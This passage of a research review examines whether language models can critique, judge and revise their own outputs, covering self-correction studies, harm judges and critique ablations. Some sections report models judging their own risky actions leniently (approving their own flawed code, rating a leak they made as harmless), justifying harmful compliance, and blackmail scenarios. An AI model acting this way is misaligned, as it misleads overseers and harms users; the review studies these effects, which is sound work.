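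Even the best model's critiques were helpful much less often than human ones. The experiment required a critique of every summary, including perfect ones, so the helpfulness scores on flawed summaries don't show how often a model would object to a good one. Labelers also missed many flaws. In a separate test on longer passages, they found a flaw in 54% of the best model's summaries when they worked alone and in 78% when they could see eight of its critiques. Some of the apparently flawless summaries may therefore have had flaws.

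Saunders and colleagues also trained models on four artificial tasks that a program could check, such as adding six-digit numbers and alphabetizing words. The trend on these tasks was similar but less consistent. They write that they have "no strong reason" to believe the improvement with scale is fundamental. They trained their models only to imitate human examples, and they don't know whether the improvement would survive reinforcement learning. Developers now use reinforcement learning routinely, and it could teach a model to write answers whose flaws its judges overlook.

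### Flaws that models detect but don't describe

A model may be able to tell that a summary is poor without being able to explain why. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had each model write two summaries for the same question and compared three measures of quality:

- Generation is the average quality of a single summary.
- Discrimination is the quality of the summary that the model itself rates as less likely to contain a flaw.
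- Critique is the quality of the summary that comes off better after the model has criticized both and a person has judged how serious each valid criticism is.

If discrimination picks better summaries than critique does, the model's yes-or-no judgement contains information that it doesn't put into words.

Choosing by discrimination or by critique beat a single summary, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. For summaries, discrimination beat critique by about the same amount at every scale. Among the artificial tasks, discrimination was ahead on a logic puzzle, but critique was ahead on addition and reading comprehension. Critique may have gained on discrimination as models grew on most of these tasks, but the opposite happened in reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the gap depends on the task and that their results don't suggest it will close in general.

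The shortfall on summaries is more striking because the comparison favoured critique. A person removed the invalid criticisms, while the model discriminated without help. However, a model can discriminate well without identifying a specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might mark a summary down because it recognizes the writing style of a labeler who often makes mistakes.

For training, this result favours filtering over rewriting, because a filter uses the model's judgement directly, while a revision can benefit from a critique only if the critique describes the flaw. But these models were from 2022 and didn't reason at length before writing a critique, so the shortfall could be smaller or larger today.

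### Measuring the gain against the room left

The generation-verification gap can understate what a strong model achieves, because the model has few errors left to remove and those are likely to be subtle. To compare models of different sizes, Song and colleagues therefore use the relative gap. Write a(x) for the share of the model's answers to question x that are right, and a′(x) for the share after filtering. Then

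relative gap = average over all questions of [a′(x) − a(x)] / [1 − a(x)]

Going from 97% to 98% on a question therefore counts as much as going from 40% to 60%.

The table shows results for the Qwen 1.5 family on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Each model wrote a short justification and a score from 1 to 10 for each of its answers, and the researchers kept the answers that scored at least 8.

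| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

Song and colleagues report that the relative gap rises with the amount of computation used in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue text. They conjecture that each tenfold increase in computation would add about the same number of percentage points to the gap. The rate of increase differs between model families. The rise also isn't perfectly steady, since the 7-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one.

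The absolute gap shows no such trend. From 4 billion parameters upwards, filtering added about two percentage points to accuracy at every size, while the share of wrong answers fell from a half to a quarter. Much of the rise in the relative gap comes from dividing a similar gain by a smaller error rate. The larger models did remove a bigger share of their errors, and probably harder ones. But filtering the 72-billion-parameter model's answers would improve accuracy hardly more than filtering the 4-billion model's.

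The smallest models gained almost nothing when they had to write out a judgement. Song and colleagues suggest that self-improvement requires some minimum ability to follow instructions and reason. But the smallest Qwen 2 model gained 3.4 points when the researchers used its probability of answering "Correct" as the score, so their statement that small models can't improve themselves is a little too strong.

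When a model checks its own answers, the writer and the checker grow together, so a further experiment separated the two trends by using different models for each role. Larger checkers produced larger gaps on the same model's answers, but with the same checker, the gap shrank as the model writing the answers grew, because its errors were harder to detect.

All these results come from models trained only to continue text. When Song and colleagues repeated part of the work on versions trained for conversation, the trend disappeared for Qwen 1.5 and Qwen 2.5. It held for Llama 2, but they tested only three Llama 2 models. Developers usually collect critiques from models that have already had some conversational training, so they can't count on the same trend.

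### The accuracy-correction paradox

Li reports an apparently opposite result, that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do. Li gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, then asked each to check and correct the solutions it had got wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Corrected after one request | Corrected over up to three rounds | Errors classed as arithmetic |
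|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 45 (26.8%) | 114 (67.9%) | 62% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 (29.1%) | 90 (60.8%) | 37% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 5 (16.7%) | 6 (20.0%) | 22% |

Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and attributes it to the depth of the errors. A weak model makes many arithmetic mistakes, which it can fix by redoing the calculation. A strong model rarely makes these mistakes, so most of its errors come from misreading the problem or reasoning about it wrongly, and a second attempt is likely to repeat them.

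The mix of errors can produce this pattern even if the strong model is better at correcting every kind. Suppose a weak model makes 20 slips and 10 misreadings in 100 problems, and corrects 40% of the slips and 5% of the misreadings. It corrects an average of 8.5 of its 30 errors, or 28%. A strong model makes 1 slip and 5 misreadings, and corrects 60% of the slips and 10% of the misreadings. It corrects an average of 1.1 of its 6 errors, or 18%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The two models' fix rates are calculated on different sets of errors, so they don't show which model is the better critic. Song and colleagues' experiment with separate checkers avoids this problem by giving every checker the same answers.

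Li's evidence for the explanation is thin. DeepSeek would have matched GPT-3.5's rate after one request with three more corrections, and the confidence intervals overlap. Claude also corrected slightly more of its errors than GPT-3.5 did, although far fewer of Claude's errors were arithmetic slips. The models classified their own errors, which is the kind of judgement in doubt here. DeepSeek's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 30, so the classification must have left out some of its errors and may have covered as few as nine.

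The difference over three rounds is much too large to be due to chance. But the score is the highest rate reached in any round, and the models retried only wrong answers, as with oracle feedback, so they could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

### Break rates in newer models

Stav and colleagues' tests of models from 2025 and 2026 include both right and wrong answers. The companies don't publish the size of several of these models, so the comparison is by ability. The table gives fix and break rates calculated from their reported outcomes. Solving a SAT puzzle means finding true or false values that satisfy every condition in a logical formula. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions, here in multiple-choice form. "Gemini Pro" refers to Gemini 2.5 Pro on the exam and Gemini 3 Pro Preview elsewhere.

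| Model | Accuracy on open-ended BBEH | SAT, fix / break | Open-ended BBEH, fix / break | Humanity's Last Exam, fix / break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 17% | 50% / 6% | 15% / 24% | 10% / 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 74% / 0% | 14% / 24% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 35% | 68% / under 1% | 22% / 7% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38% | 58% / under 1% | 24% / 25% | 19% / 52% |
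| Gemini Pro | 81% | 100% / 0% | 9% / under 1% | 16% / 27% |

On the open-ended reasoning tasks, Gemini Pro corrected the smallest share of its errors, as Li's paradox predicts. On SAT it corrected all of them, though it had failed only 3% of the puzzles. The paradox therefore doesn't always hold. Errors in a SAT solution may stay easy to find however strong the model is, because each condition is simple to check.

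Break rates reflect ability more clearly. Gemini Pro had the lowest break rate on all three tests, tied with Claude Haiku on SAT. A mix of easy and hard cases may partly explain this too. A weak model gets some multiple-choice questions right by luck, and it can easily change those answers to wrong ones when it reviews them.

Small models show the same weakness. In *The Calibration Floor*, Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters were far more likely to change an answer, and to make it worse, than models with 4 to 12 billion, which mostly kept their answers. According to the paper, small models have plenty of errors to fix but can't tell which answers are wrong, while larger ones can tell better but have little left to gain. The study also tested two much larger models, one with 550 billion parameters. Their scores rose by as much as 27.5 points after revision, but the whole net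 gain came from formatting. The scoring program couldn't read many of these two models' answers, so these results are weak evidence.

Other results give more support to an improvement with size. *ScRPO* (2025) trains models to correct their own mathematical errors, and reports that a 7-billion-parameter model earned higher rewards for correction than a 1.5-billion-parameter one throughout training. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) concludes that newer models are increasingly capable of genuine self-correction, and that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently over repeated revisions, though with diminishing returns. Some of the methods it tested searched the web, so not all of its evidence concerns self-critique.

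A strong model can also explain its own mistakes convincingly even when its judgement is poor. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers' ages. Five of the six were no more likely to be right when they were more confident. After learning the true ages, one model acknowledged its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, yet it had been the least accurate and most confident of the six when it saw the answers without context. The study used only three texts, so it can't show how common this is.

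If a developer labels every revision as the better answer, the model's ability affects both the number and quality of useful preference pairs. On 100 open-ended BBEH questions, Claude Haiku 4.5's revisions would give about 17 pairs in which correctness changed, with 41% of them mislabelled. Gemini 3 Pro Preview would give about 2, with 18% mislabelled. DeepSeek V3.1, a much weaker model than Gemini on these tasks, would give between 16 and 17, with only 15% mislabelled. To get as many useful pairs from Gemini as from either of the other models, the developer would need more than seven times as many questions, or much harder ones.

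## Can models judge the harm in their own responses?

Whether a response is harmful is partly a matter of opinion, unlike the answer to a mathematics problem or puzzle, so researchers usually compare a model's judgement with people's. They test three abilities that are easy to confuse: saying whether a single response is harmful, choosing the less harmful of two, and explaining what is harmful about a response.

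A model can be good at identifying harmful responses, ranking two responses by harm, or explaining the harm, and still be bad at the others. If it calls almost everything harmful, its verdicts on single responses are useless, but it may still rank two responses correctly. It may also rank two harmful responses correctly without recognizing that both are harmful. Even when its verdict is correct, its explanation can be wrong. Similarly, Saunders and colleagues' models could often tell that a summary was flawed without describing the flaw.

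The revision stage of Constitutional AI relies mainly on the model's ability to explain what is harmful in a draft, because Bai and colleagues revised every draft without first asking whether it was harmful. That made sense when most drafts were harmful. With a better-behaved model, the developer also needs the model to judge whether each draft is harmful, so as to leave harmless ones alone. The model must be able to choose between two responses when a developer wants to check that a revision is an improvement, or to build preference pairs.

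### Choosing the less harmful response

Bai and colleagues mostly tested whether models could pick the better of two responses. They used 438 pairs that Anthropic researchers had written and ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models already picked the better response in well over 90% of the 221 older pairs, so the researchers added 217 harder ones, mainly subtle tests of harmlessness. In some of these, an evasive reply counts as worse than one that is both harmless and useful.

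Accuracy rose with model size, and the larger models did considerably better when they reasoned step by step before choosing. Averaging over five lines of reasoning helped a little more. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human judgements. Developers have since built much stronger models. But the test measures agreement with the people who wrote it, and other people might rank some of the pairs differently.

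Two smaller tests covered the other abilities. In one, models judged whether the assistant had behaved harmfully or ethically in each of 254 conversations. Two people had given every conversation either the lowest or the highest possible harm rating, so there were no borderline cases. In the other, models sorted 287 harmful conversations into nine types of harm. This second test came closest to measuring whether models could explain the harm, but a model can name the right type without finding the sentence that needs to change.

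The critiques themselves show how much harder explanation is. In one published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. By the second revision, the reply calls stealing "unethical and illegal", yet the next critique complains that it should point out that theft is illegal. The critique after that objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though the user hasn't mentioned any. (One of the 16 critique instructions asks whether a response is suitable for children.)

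### Confidence with and without reasoning

A judge is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80% of the choices it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Bai and colleagues found that their model's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated when it chose without reasoning first. They used these probabilities directly as labels for the preference model, which worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1.

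Step-by-step reasoning made the choices more accurate but the probabilities far too confident. The reasoning typically stated which response was better, so the model picked that response with a probability close to 100%. That probability shows only that the choice agrees with the reasoning, which may be wrong. Models trained on these probabilities gave more extreme responses. Limiting ("clamping") the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% helped more.

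Clamping is a strong correction. On average, training on 60% labels has the same effect as training on all-or-nothing labels when 40% of them are wrong at random. The preference model learns to separate the two responses' scores by only about 0.4, compared with about 4.6 for 99% labels. Clamping prevents extreme scores, but it doesn't make the labels well calibrated, because a choice that is almost certainly right and one that is right two times in three can both be labeled 60%.

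### Missed harm and false alarms

A model judging a single response can miss harm or flag harmless text. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) measured both errors with GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Each model judged 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses of its own, and the same number from the other model. Each judgment used a new prompt containing only the response and a question about harm, placed either before or after the response.

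| Judge | Writer of the responses | Harmful flagged, question first | Harmless flagged, question first | Harmful flagged, question last | Harmless flagged, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96% | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96% | 42% | 98% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 38% |

Both models caught nearly all the harmful responses. Each missed one or two of its own and none of the other model's, but with 50 responses in each group that difference could easily be chance. False alarms varied much more. When the question came first, Llama 2 flagged even instructions for opening a spreadsheet. Moving the question to the end cut its false alarms on its own responses from 42% to 9% without making it miss more harmful responses.

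Llama 2 was also much less likely to judge a harmless response harmful when it had written the response itself than when GPT-3.5 had. It may be more lenient towards familiar writing, but the two sets contained different texts, so the experiment can't show whether authorship or content made the difference. The harmful examples were also easy to recognize, at least for Llama 2, because the researchers had hand-picked explicitly harmful ones.

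False alarms matter more when fewer responses are harmful. Suppose a judge flags 98% of harmful responses and 9% of harmless ones, as Llama 2 did with its own. If 600 of 1,000 responses are harmful, it flags 588 of them and 36 harmless ones, so 94% of its flags are correct. If only 10 are harmful, it flags nearly all of them but also about 89 harmless ones, so about 10% of its flags are correct. In the second case, a developer who revised every flagged response would mostly be rewriting harmless ones, and could teach the model to be too cautious.

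Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, tested whether models would flag 100 ordinary requests as harmful. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 flagged none, and the small model Vicuna flagged 2%. When the researchers added an irrelevant string of text to the same requests, Vicuna flagged 91% and Llama 2 flagged 11%, while Llama 3 and GPT-4 still flagged none. The models judged requests, not responses, but the results show that a low false-alarm rate on clean examples may not hold on messier ones.

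### Recognizing harm after complying

A model that helps with a harmful request because it doesn't realize the request is harmful probably won't judge its response harmful either, since the same mistaken belief will shape both the response and the verdict. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studies a different problem, in which a reasoning model clearly understands that a request is harmful but finds a justification for fulfilling it. A critic that accepted the same justification wouldn't object to the response.

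But a model can comply with a request without judging it harmless. The model that wrote Constitutional AI's drafts, for example, hadn't been asked to consider harm. Models also write their responses one token at a time, and Phute and colleagues note that once a model has begun a reply by agreeing to help, it tends to keep complying. A model acting as a critic sees the finished response and is asked whether it is harmful.

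Models can recognize that a request is harmful and still carry it out. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning had undone their safety training, some models reliably carried out harmful requests but still rated those requests as serious policy violations that a safe assistant should refuse. Models that had lost their safety training through supervised fine-tuning also lost much of their ability to recognize harm. Self-critique can therefore help correct a model's harmful behaviour only if the model can still recognize the harm.

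### Judging its own response

A model that rates its own responses as safer than other models' may be biased, or it may write safer responses. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates these explanations by comparing a judge's scores for its own responses with reference judgements of their quality. Another way is to keep the text the same and change only how it is presented to the judge.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Self-Attribution Bias*, testing ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. They asked each model to rate actions, such as code changes or emails, either when a user presented them in a new conversation or right after the model's own turn containing them. Models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared in their own turn. In one test, hidden instructions led models to write a security flaw into code, and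 the models were five times as likely to approve that code in their own turn as in a new conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself.

The bias also made ratings less informative, because it raised the scores of bad work more than those of good work. When the model rated code in a new conversation, a correct piece had about a 99% chance of outscoring an incorrect one. This chance fell to 92% when the model rated its code in a later turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same turn.

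Telling the model that it had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of 10. The bias was strongest when the model really had written the code and the conversation showed this. It often disappeared when researchers inserted another model's code into the judging model's turn, so tests that use code from other models can miss the bias.

Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently help. By contrast, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that long reasoning made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers to another model's right ones. Reasoning may help more there because the judge can work out the right answer, and a risk rating doesn't have one.

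These results are directly relevant to Constitutional AI, where the critique request follows the draft in the same conversation, as it did when Khullar and colleagues found leniency. But many of the critique instructions encourage harsher judgments, since they ask how the response is harmful, as if harm were certain. Khullar and colleagues asked for neutral ratings, mostly of code and computer actions, so their results don't show which effect would be stronger. When a model judges whether a draft needs revising, the results suggest copying the draft into a new conversation as a simple precaution.

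There is less evidence that models favour their own family when they judge harm in a new conversation. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, found no strong sign that its three judges treated related models more leniently. *MHSafeEval* (2026) concluded much the same for mental-health conversations, because GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite agreed about equally often on responses from GPT-3.5 (60%) and Gemini 2.5 (62%). That test is weak, because two judges that favoured their own families equally could produce the same pattern. The low agreement is more worrying, because the choice of judge would change the verdict on about four in ten responses.

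### Apologies, rules and missing context

Judges also react to wording that has nothing to do with harm. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, on pairs of responses to 576 sensitive prompts. The judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 62 to 71% of cases, and in fewer than 60% of those about self-harm. Agreement was much higher, at 90%, on Bai and colleagues' older pairs, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges could also declare a tie, and the responses they compared were ordinary model output rather than examples written to make a point.

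The researchers then added an apology and a refusal to the start of a response, left the rest unchanged, and asked the judge models which version was safer. The correct answer was a tie, since any harmful content was still there. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version almost every time. Most of the other judges also favoured it, although Command R Plus was hardly affected and Command R preferred the original. Larger models agreed with people more often, but the added text didn't consistently affect them less.

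In a more realistic test, the researchers added the apology to all of one model's responses and compared them with another model's. This raised the first model's win rate by as much as 15 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two responses could shift the result by 29 points. A developer who asks a model whether a revision is less harmful than the draft faces the same problem, because revisions of harmful drafts often begin by objecting to the request. The judge may reward the objection even if harmful advice follows it.

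A written rule may influence a judge less than the developer expects. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges different definitions of "unsafe". Removing the definition barely changed the judges' accuracy, presumably because the definition matched what they had already learned. When the researchers changed the definition, for instance so that any mention of sexual content was unsafe and any mention of self-harm was safe, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on a set of multilingual prompts, when they should have changed more than 15%.

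The judges could follow unfamiliar rules when the rules didn't conflict with their safety training. Most made no mistakes when told that only ball sports were unsafe. When the researchers kept the changed definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges adjusted more than twice as many verdicts. Bai and colleagues' judge hadn't been trained to be harmless, so it may have followed its written principles more closely than a current model would. A developer who writes new principles for an already trained model should check that the principles change its verdicts.

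Extra facts helped when they were new to the judge. Alloula and colleagues gave the judges explanations of recent slang and events. This raised their average F1 score, which penalizes both missed harm and false alarms, by 0.06. Explanations of regional terms in other languages gave no consistent benefit, probably because the judges had already learned most of the terms.

A model can miss faults in a response if it lacks the information needed to check it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested whether three judges could find claims that a source didn't support. They scored 57 to 59% without the source and 78 to 80% with it, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. The most expensive judge without the source did worse than the cheapest with it. The experiment wasn't about harm, but a critic of medical advice has a similar problem if it isn't given the patient's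 age or other medicines. Revising a response on such a critic's feedback can also make it worse. On a test of following instructions, a model's responses met 84% of the requirements before revision and 70% after it revised them on the advice of a judge that couldn't see the instructions.

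## Do revisions act on the critiques?

When a model criticizes its draft and then writes a better version, the request to revise may have been enough to produce the improvement without the critique. In the wifi example, the second instruction asked for a rewrite without the harmful content, and a model that can follow that instruction hardly needs to be told that hacking invades a neighbour's privacy. Similarly, in Li's test, Claude 3 Haiku corrected many more wrong answers than it had flagged as wrong.

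Write Q₀ for the average quality of the drafts, Q₁ for direct revisions (requested without a critique) and Q₂ for critiqued revisions. The total gain splits into two parts:

Q₂ − Q₀ = (Q₁ − Q₀) + (Q₂ − Q₁)

The difference in quality between a draft and its critiqued revision combines the effect of asking for a revision with the effect of the critique. An experiment that compares only the draft and the critiqued revision measures both effects together, so it can't show whether the critique did anything.

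### Four ways to test a critique

The simplest test is to compare revisions made with and without the critique. This measures the effect of including a critique, but besides diagnosing problems, a critique reminds the model of the task's aims and gives it more text to work from. Either could help even if the diagnosis is wrong.

Researchers can separate these effects by replacing the critique with a generic one, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code". If the revisions are just as good, the original critique's specific complaints added nothing beyond a reminder to improve the answer. Researchers can also substitute a critique of another answer, which keeps the length and tone but makes the specific complaints irrelevant.

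The last test is to corrupt the critique, for instance by attributing a bug to the wrong line of a program. If the model then rewrites that line, it is acting on the critique. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because the model may ignore all critiques or may have noticed that this one was wrong.

Researchers have run similar tests on the reasoning that models write before answering. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) describes corrupting one step and having the model regenerate everything after it. On the ten questions tested, the model could often recover, which suggests that many steps were unnecessary.

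*Thought Branches* (2025) tested models in scenarios where they could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Inserting handwritten sentences, or sentences from another context, into a model's reasoning barely changed how often it did either. Sentences the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects. Models often ignored inserted text that didn't fit, so a test that swaps in a different critique could make critiques look less influential than they are. A safer test would sample several critiques of one draft and compare the resulting revisions.

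### Three ablations compared

An ablation removes or weakens one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Three of the studies already described ablate the critiques.

| Study and task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, harmlessness, small models | Critique or none | Critiqued revisions scored higher |
| Bai and colleagues, harmlessness, large models | Critique or none | Little or no difference |
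| Madaan and colleagues, sentiment reversal | Specific, generic or no feedback | 43.2, 31.2 and 0 |
| Madaan and colleagues, acronyms | Specific, generic or no feedback | 56.4, 54.0 and 48.0 |
| Madaan and colleagues, code speed | Specific, generic or no feedback | 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 |
| Saunders and colleagues, summaries | Best of several critiques, or one direct revision | Critiqued revisions did better |
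| Saunders and colleagues, summaries | Best of several critiques, or best of eight direct revisions | Direct revisions possibly did better |

Bai and colleagues used their preference model to score the harmlessness of revisions written with and without critiques. They write that critiques made no noticeable difference for large models, although they say in a graph caption that critiqued revisions were always slightly better. They also warn that the preference model's high scores are less reliable, so the scores could fail to reflect a real difference between two good revisions.

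"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" reports that its 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally more harmless than the drafts. This would be expected if most of the improvement came from the request to revise rather than the critiques.

Their grocery-theft example suggests that critiques had some influence, though. After the model called its first revision "perfect," it changed only a few words. When the next critique asked for stronger discouragement, the new version ended with "Please do not commit a crime." After the misplaced critique about young children, the final version dropped every mention of the law, which left out something true. But each critique instruction came with its own revision instruction, which may have asked for the same change.

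In the code task from Madaan and colleagues, ChatGPT sped up 23.9% of programs before any revision. Revising without feedback added 0.9 percentage points, generic feedback added another 1.2, and making the feedback specific added another 1.5. A quarter of this small gain came from revising without feedback, and less than half came from making the feedback specific.

The zero for sentiment reversal is harder to interpret, because the paper reports only that the task fails without feedback. ChatGPT may have left its text almost unchanged, which would have given the judge no reason to prefer the new version.

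Saunders and colleagues trained their models on human examples of both revising from a critique and revising directly. The model could keep its original summary if it rated the revision as more likely to contain a flaw. Critiqued revisions beat direct ones only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful, which takes more computation than a single direct revision. When the researchers instead sampled eight direct revisions and kept the one the model rated best, the results were at least as good as those from critiques. The measurements are noisy, so it is uncertain which of the two methods is better.

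None of the three studies swapped or corrupted the critiques, so they show how much a critique step adds to the score but provide less evidence about whether the model acted on the particular faults it had named.

### Why the results differ between tasks

Some revision requests already contain most of what the model needs to know. "Remove all harmful content" states the aim, and so does a request for faster code. In sentiment reversal, the aim also included stronger and more colourful language, but the model learned this from the worked examples of feedback, so removing the feedback removed that information too. The large effect of feedback on this task may therefore come from telling the model what to aim for, which a fuller revision request could do without a critique.

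The effect of model size also varied. Critiques helped Bai and colleagues' small models, but Saunders and colleagues' small models gained nothing from either kind of revision. When Saunders and colleagues' small models had to submit a revision, they were exceptionally bad at using critiques. A plausible reason for the difference is that a model that notices harm in its draft can replace the draft with a simple refusal, but to correct a summary it has to go back to the passage and get the detail right.

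Some models can't use feedback even when it is good. Madaan and colleagues tried their method on Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, and gave it correct feedback when it couldn't write its own. The model often repeated its answer or invented a conversation instead of revising.

### Planted errors and graded feedback

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured the value of feedback on answers with known errors. The experiment started with answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash then planted errors in the answers, one at a time. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command, so that the command deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones.

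Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answers with different amounts of feedback. A judge given the right correction checked whether the error was gone. The table shows the percentage of errors fixed.

| Reviser | No feedback | Told only that something is wrong | Told what is wrong | Told how to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 59.5 | 65.9 | 80.8 |

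Asked only to improve the answer, Gemini fixed nine tenths of the errors that it fixed with full feedback, and Qwen fixed about three fifths. More detailed feedback helped both models, so they were using its content. Gemini's high score without feedback may be inflated, because the same model had planted the errors. The feedback also came from a model that had exact information about the errors, which a self-critic lacks.

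Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, without telling it about the errors. It preferred the version written without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the version written with feedback in 27.2%. In the 205 cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that revision just 54.6% of the time.

An ablation scored by a model can therefore underestimate the value of feedback. This could have happened in Constitutional AI if the preference model missed subtle improvements that some critiques produced. A general-purpose judge's mistakes don't show that it did, because a preference model trained on human judgements of harm may make different ones.

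### When the feedback is right

Inaccurate critiques are one reason revisions fail. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether revisions still fail when the feedback is good. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted nine tasks and had up to ten chances to correct their mistakes. GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answers, and full solutions where available, and wrote feedback on each wrong answer without revealing the right one.

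The content of the feedback mattered a lot. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick reached about 47% accuracy when told only that its answers were wrong and 73% with detailed feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. After ten rounds, even the best models were 15 to 25% below the accuracy the researchers estimated they would reach if they used all the good feedback.

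The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the errors that Claude 3.7 still made on four of the tasks. It attributed 63 to 100% of them to resistance, meaning that Claude had received clear and accurate feedback but had not incorporated it. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked.

"Resistance" may be too strong a word for some of these failures, since a model that doesn't know a name can't supply it just by being told that its first guess was wrong. But on multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after being told those were wrong, even though others remained. Discarding answers the model had already tried helped but didn't close the gap.

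The cause of this behaviour is still unknown. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found no clear link between it and the model's confidence, the familiarity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models got stuck on different questions.

Newer models do much better on simple requests. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write text that met exact requirements, such as a word count or a list of words to include. After each attempt, a program reported every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

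Part of that experiment is close to an ideal test of whether feedback causes a revision. The researchers kept a draft fixed, changed only the number of words the feedback asked the model to add or remove, and measured the resulting change in length. Gemma 2 9B followed the requests fairly closely. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model typically left the word count unchanged, whether the feedback asked it to cut ten words or add twenty. Larger Qwen3 models weren't consistently more accurate than smaller ones.

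Counting words is much simpler than acting on a criticism of an argument, but strong models can also use feedback on harder tasks. When Lee and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.1 which checklist items its answers had missed, the share of answers that satisfied the whole checklist rose from 18.7% to 98.4% by the fifth attempt. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B gained only 28.7 points. In the earlier experiment with half a checklist, models mostly fixed the items they were shown, which is good evidence that the content of the feedback directed the revision.

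*Feedback as an Interface* (2026) reports that reorganizing or shortening feedback on a translation changed how models revised it, even when the score and main recommendation stayed the same. A test that changes a critique's content to see whether the revision changes should therefore keep the format constant.

### Whether the critique earns its place in training

A reviser that follows critiques closely benefits from the right ones and suffers from the wrong ones. Let q be the share of critiques that are right, g the average gain from following a right one, l the average loss from following a wrong one, and d the average gain from direct revision. The critique step improves the training data only if

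qg − (1 − q)l > d

Suppose 60% of critiques are right, following a right one gains 10 points, following a wrong one loses 5, and revising without a critique gains 5. Following every critique then gains 4 points on average, which is worse than revising without one. If the model could recognize the wrong critiques and revise without them, the average gain would rise to 8 points, and the critique step would be worthwhile.

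For a large model removing obvious harm, d is probably high, and Bai and colleagues' results give little reason to generate critiques. A developer could instead use the computation to have the model write a second direct revision each time and keep the better one. Saunders and colleagues' results support this approach for summaries, but it requires a model that can tell which revision is better.

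The case for critiques is stronger when the revision request leaves out something the model needs to consider. Bai and colleagues thought critiques might help models uncover subtle harms, but they didn't test this separately. They also never trained a model on revisions written without critiques, so their experiment doesn't show how much the critiques affected the final model. A developer could find out by training one small model on each kind of revision and having people compare the two models.

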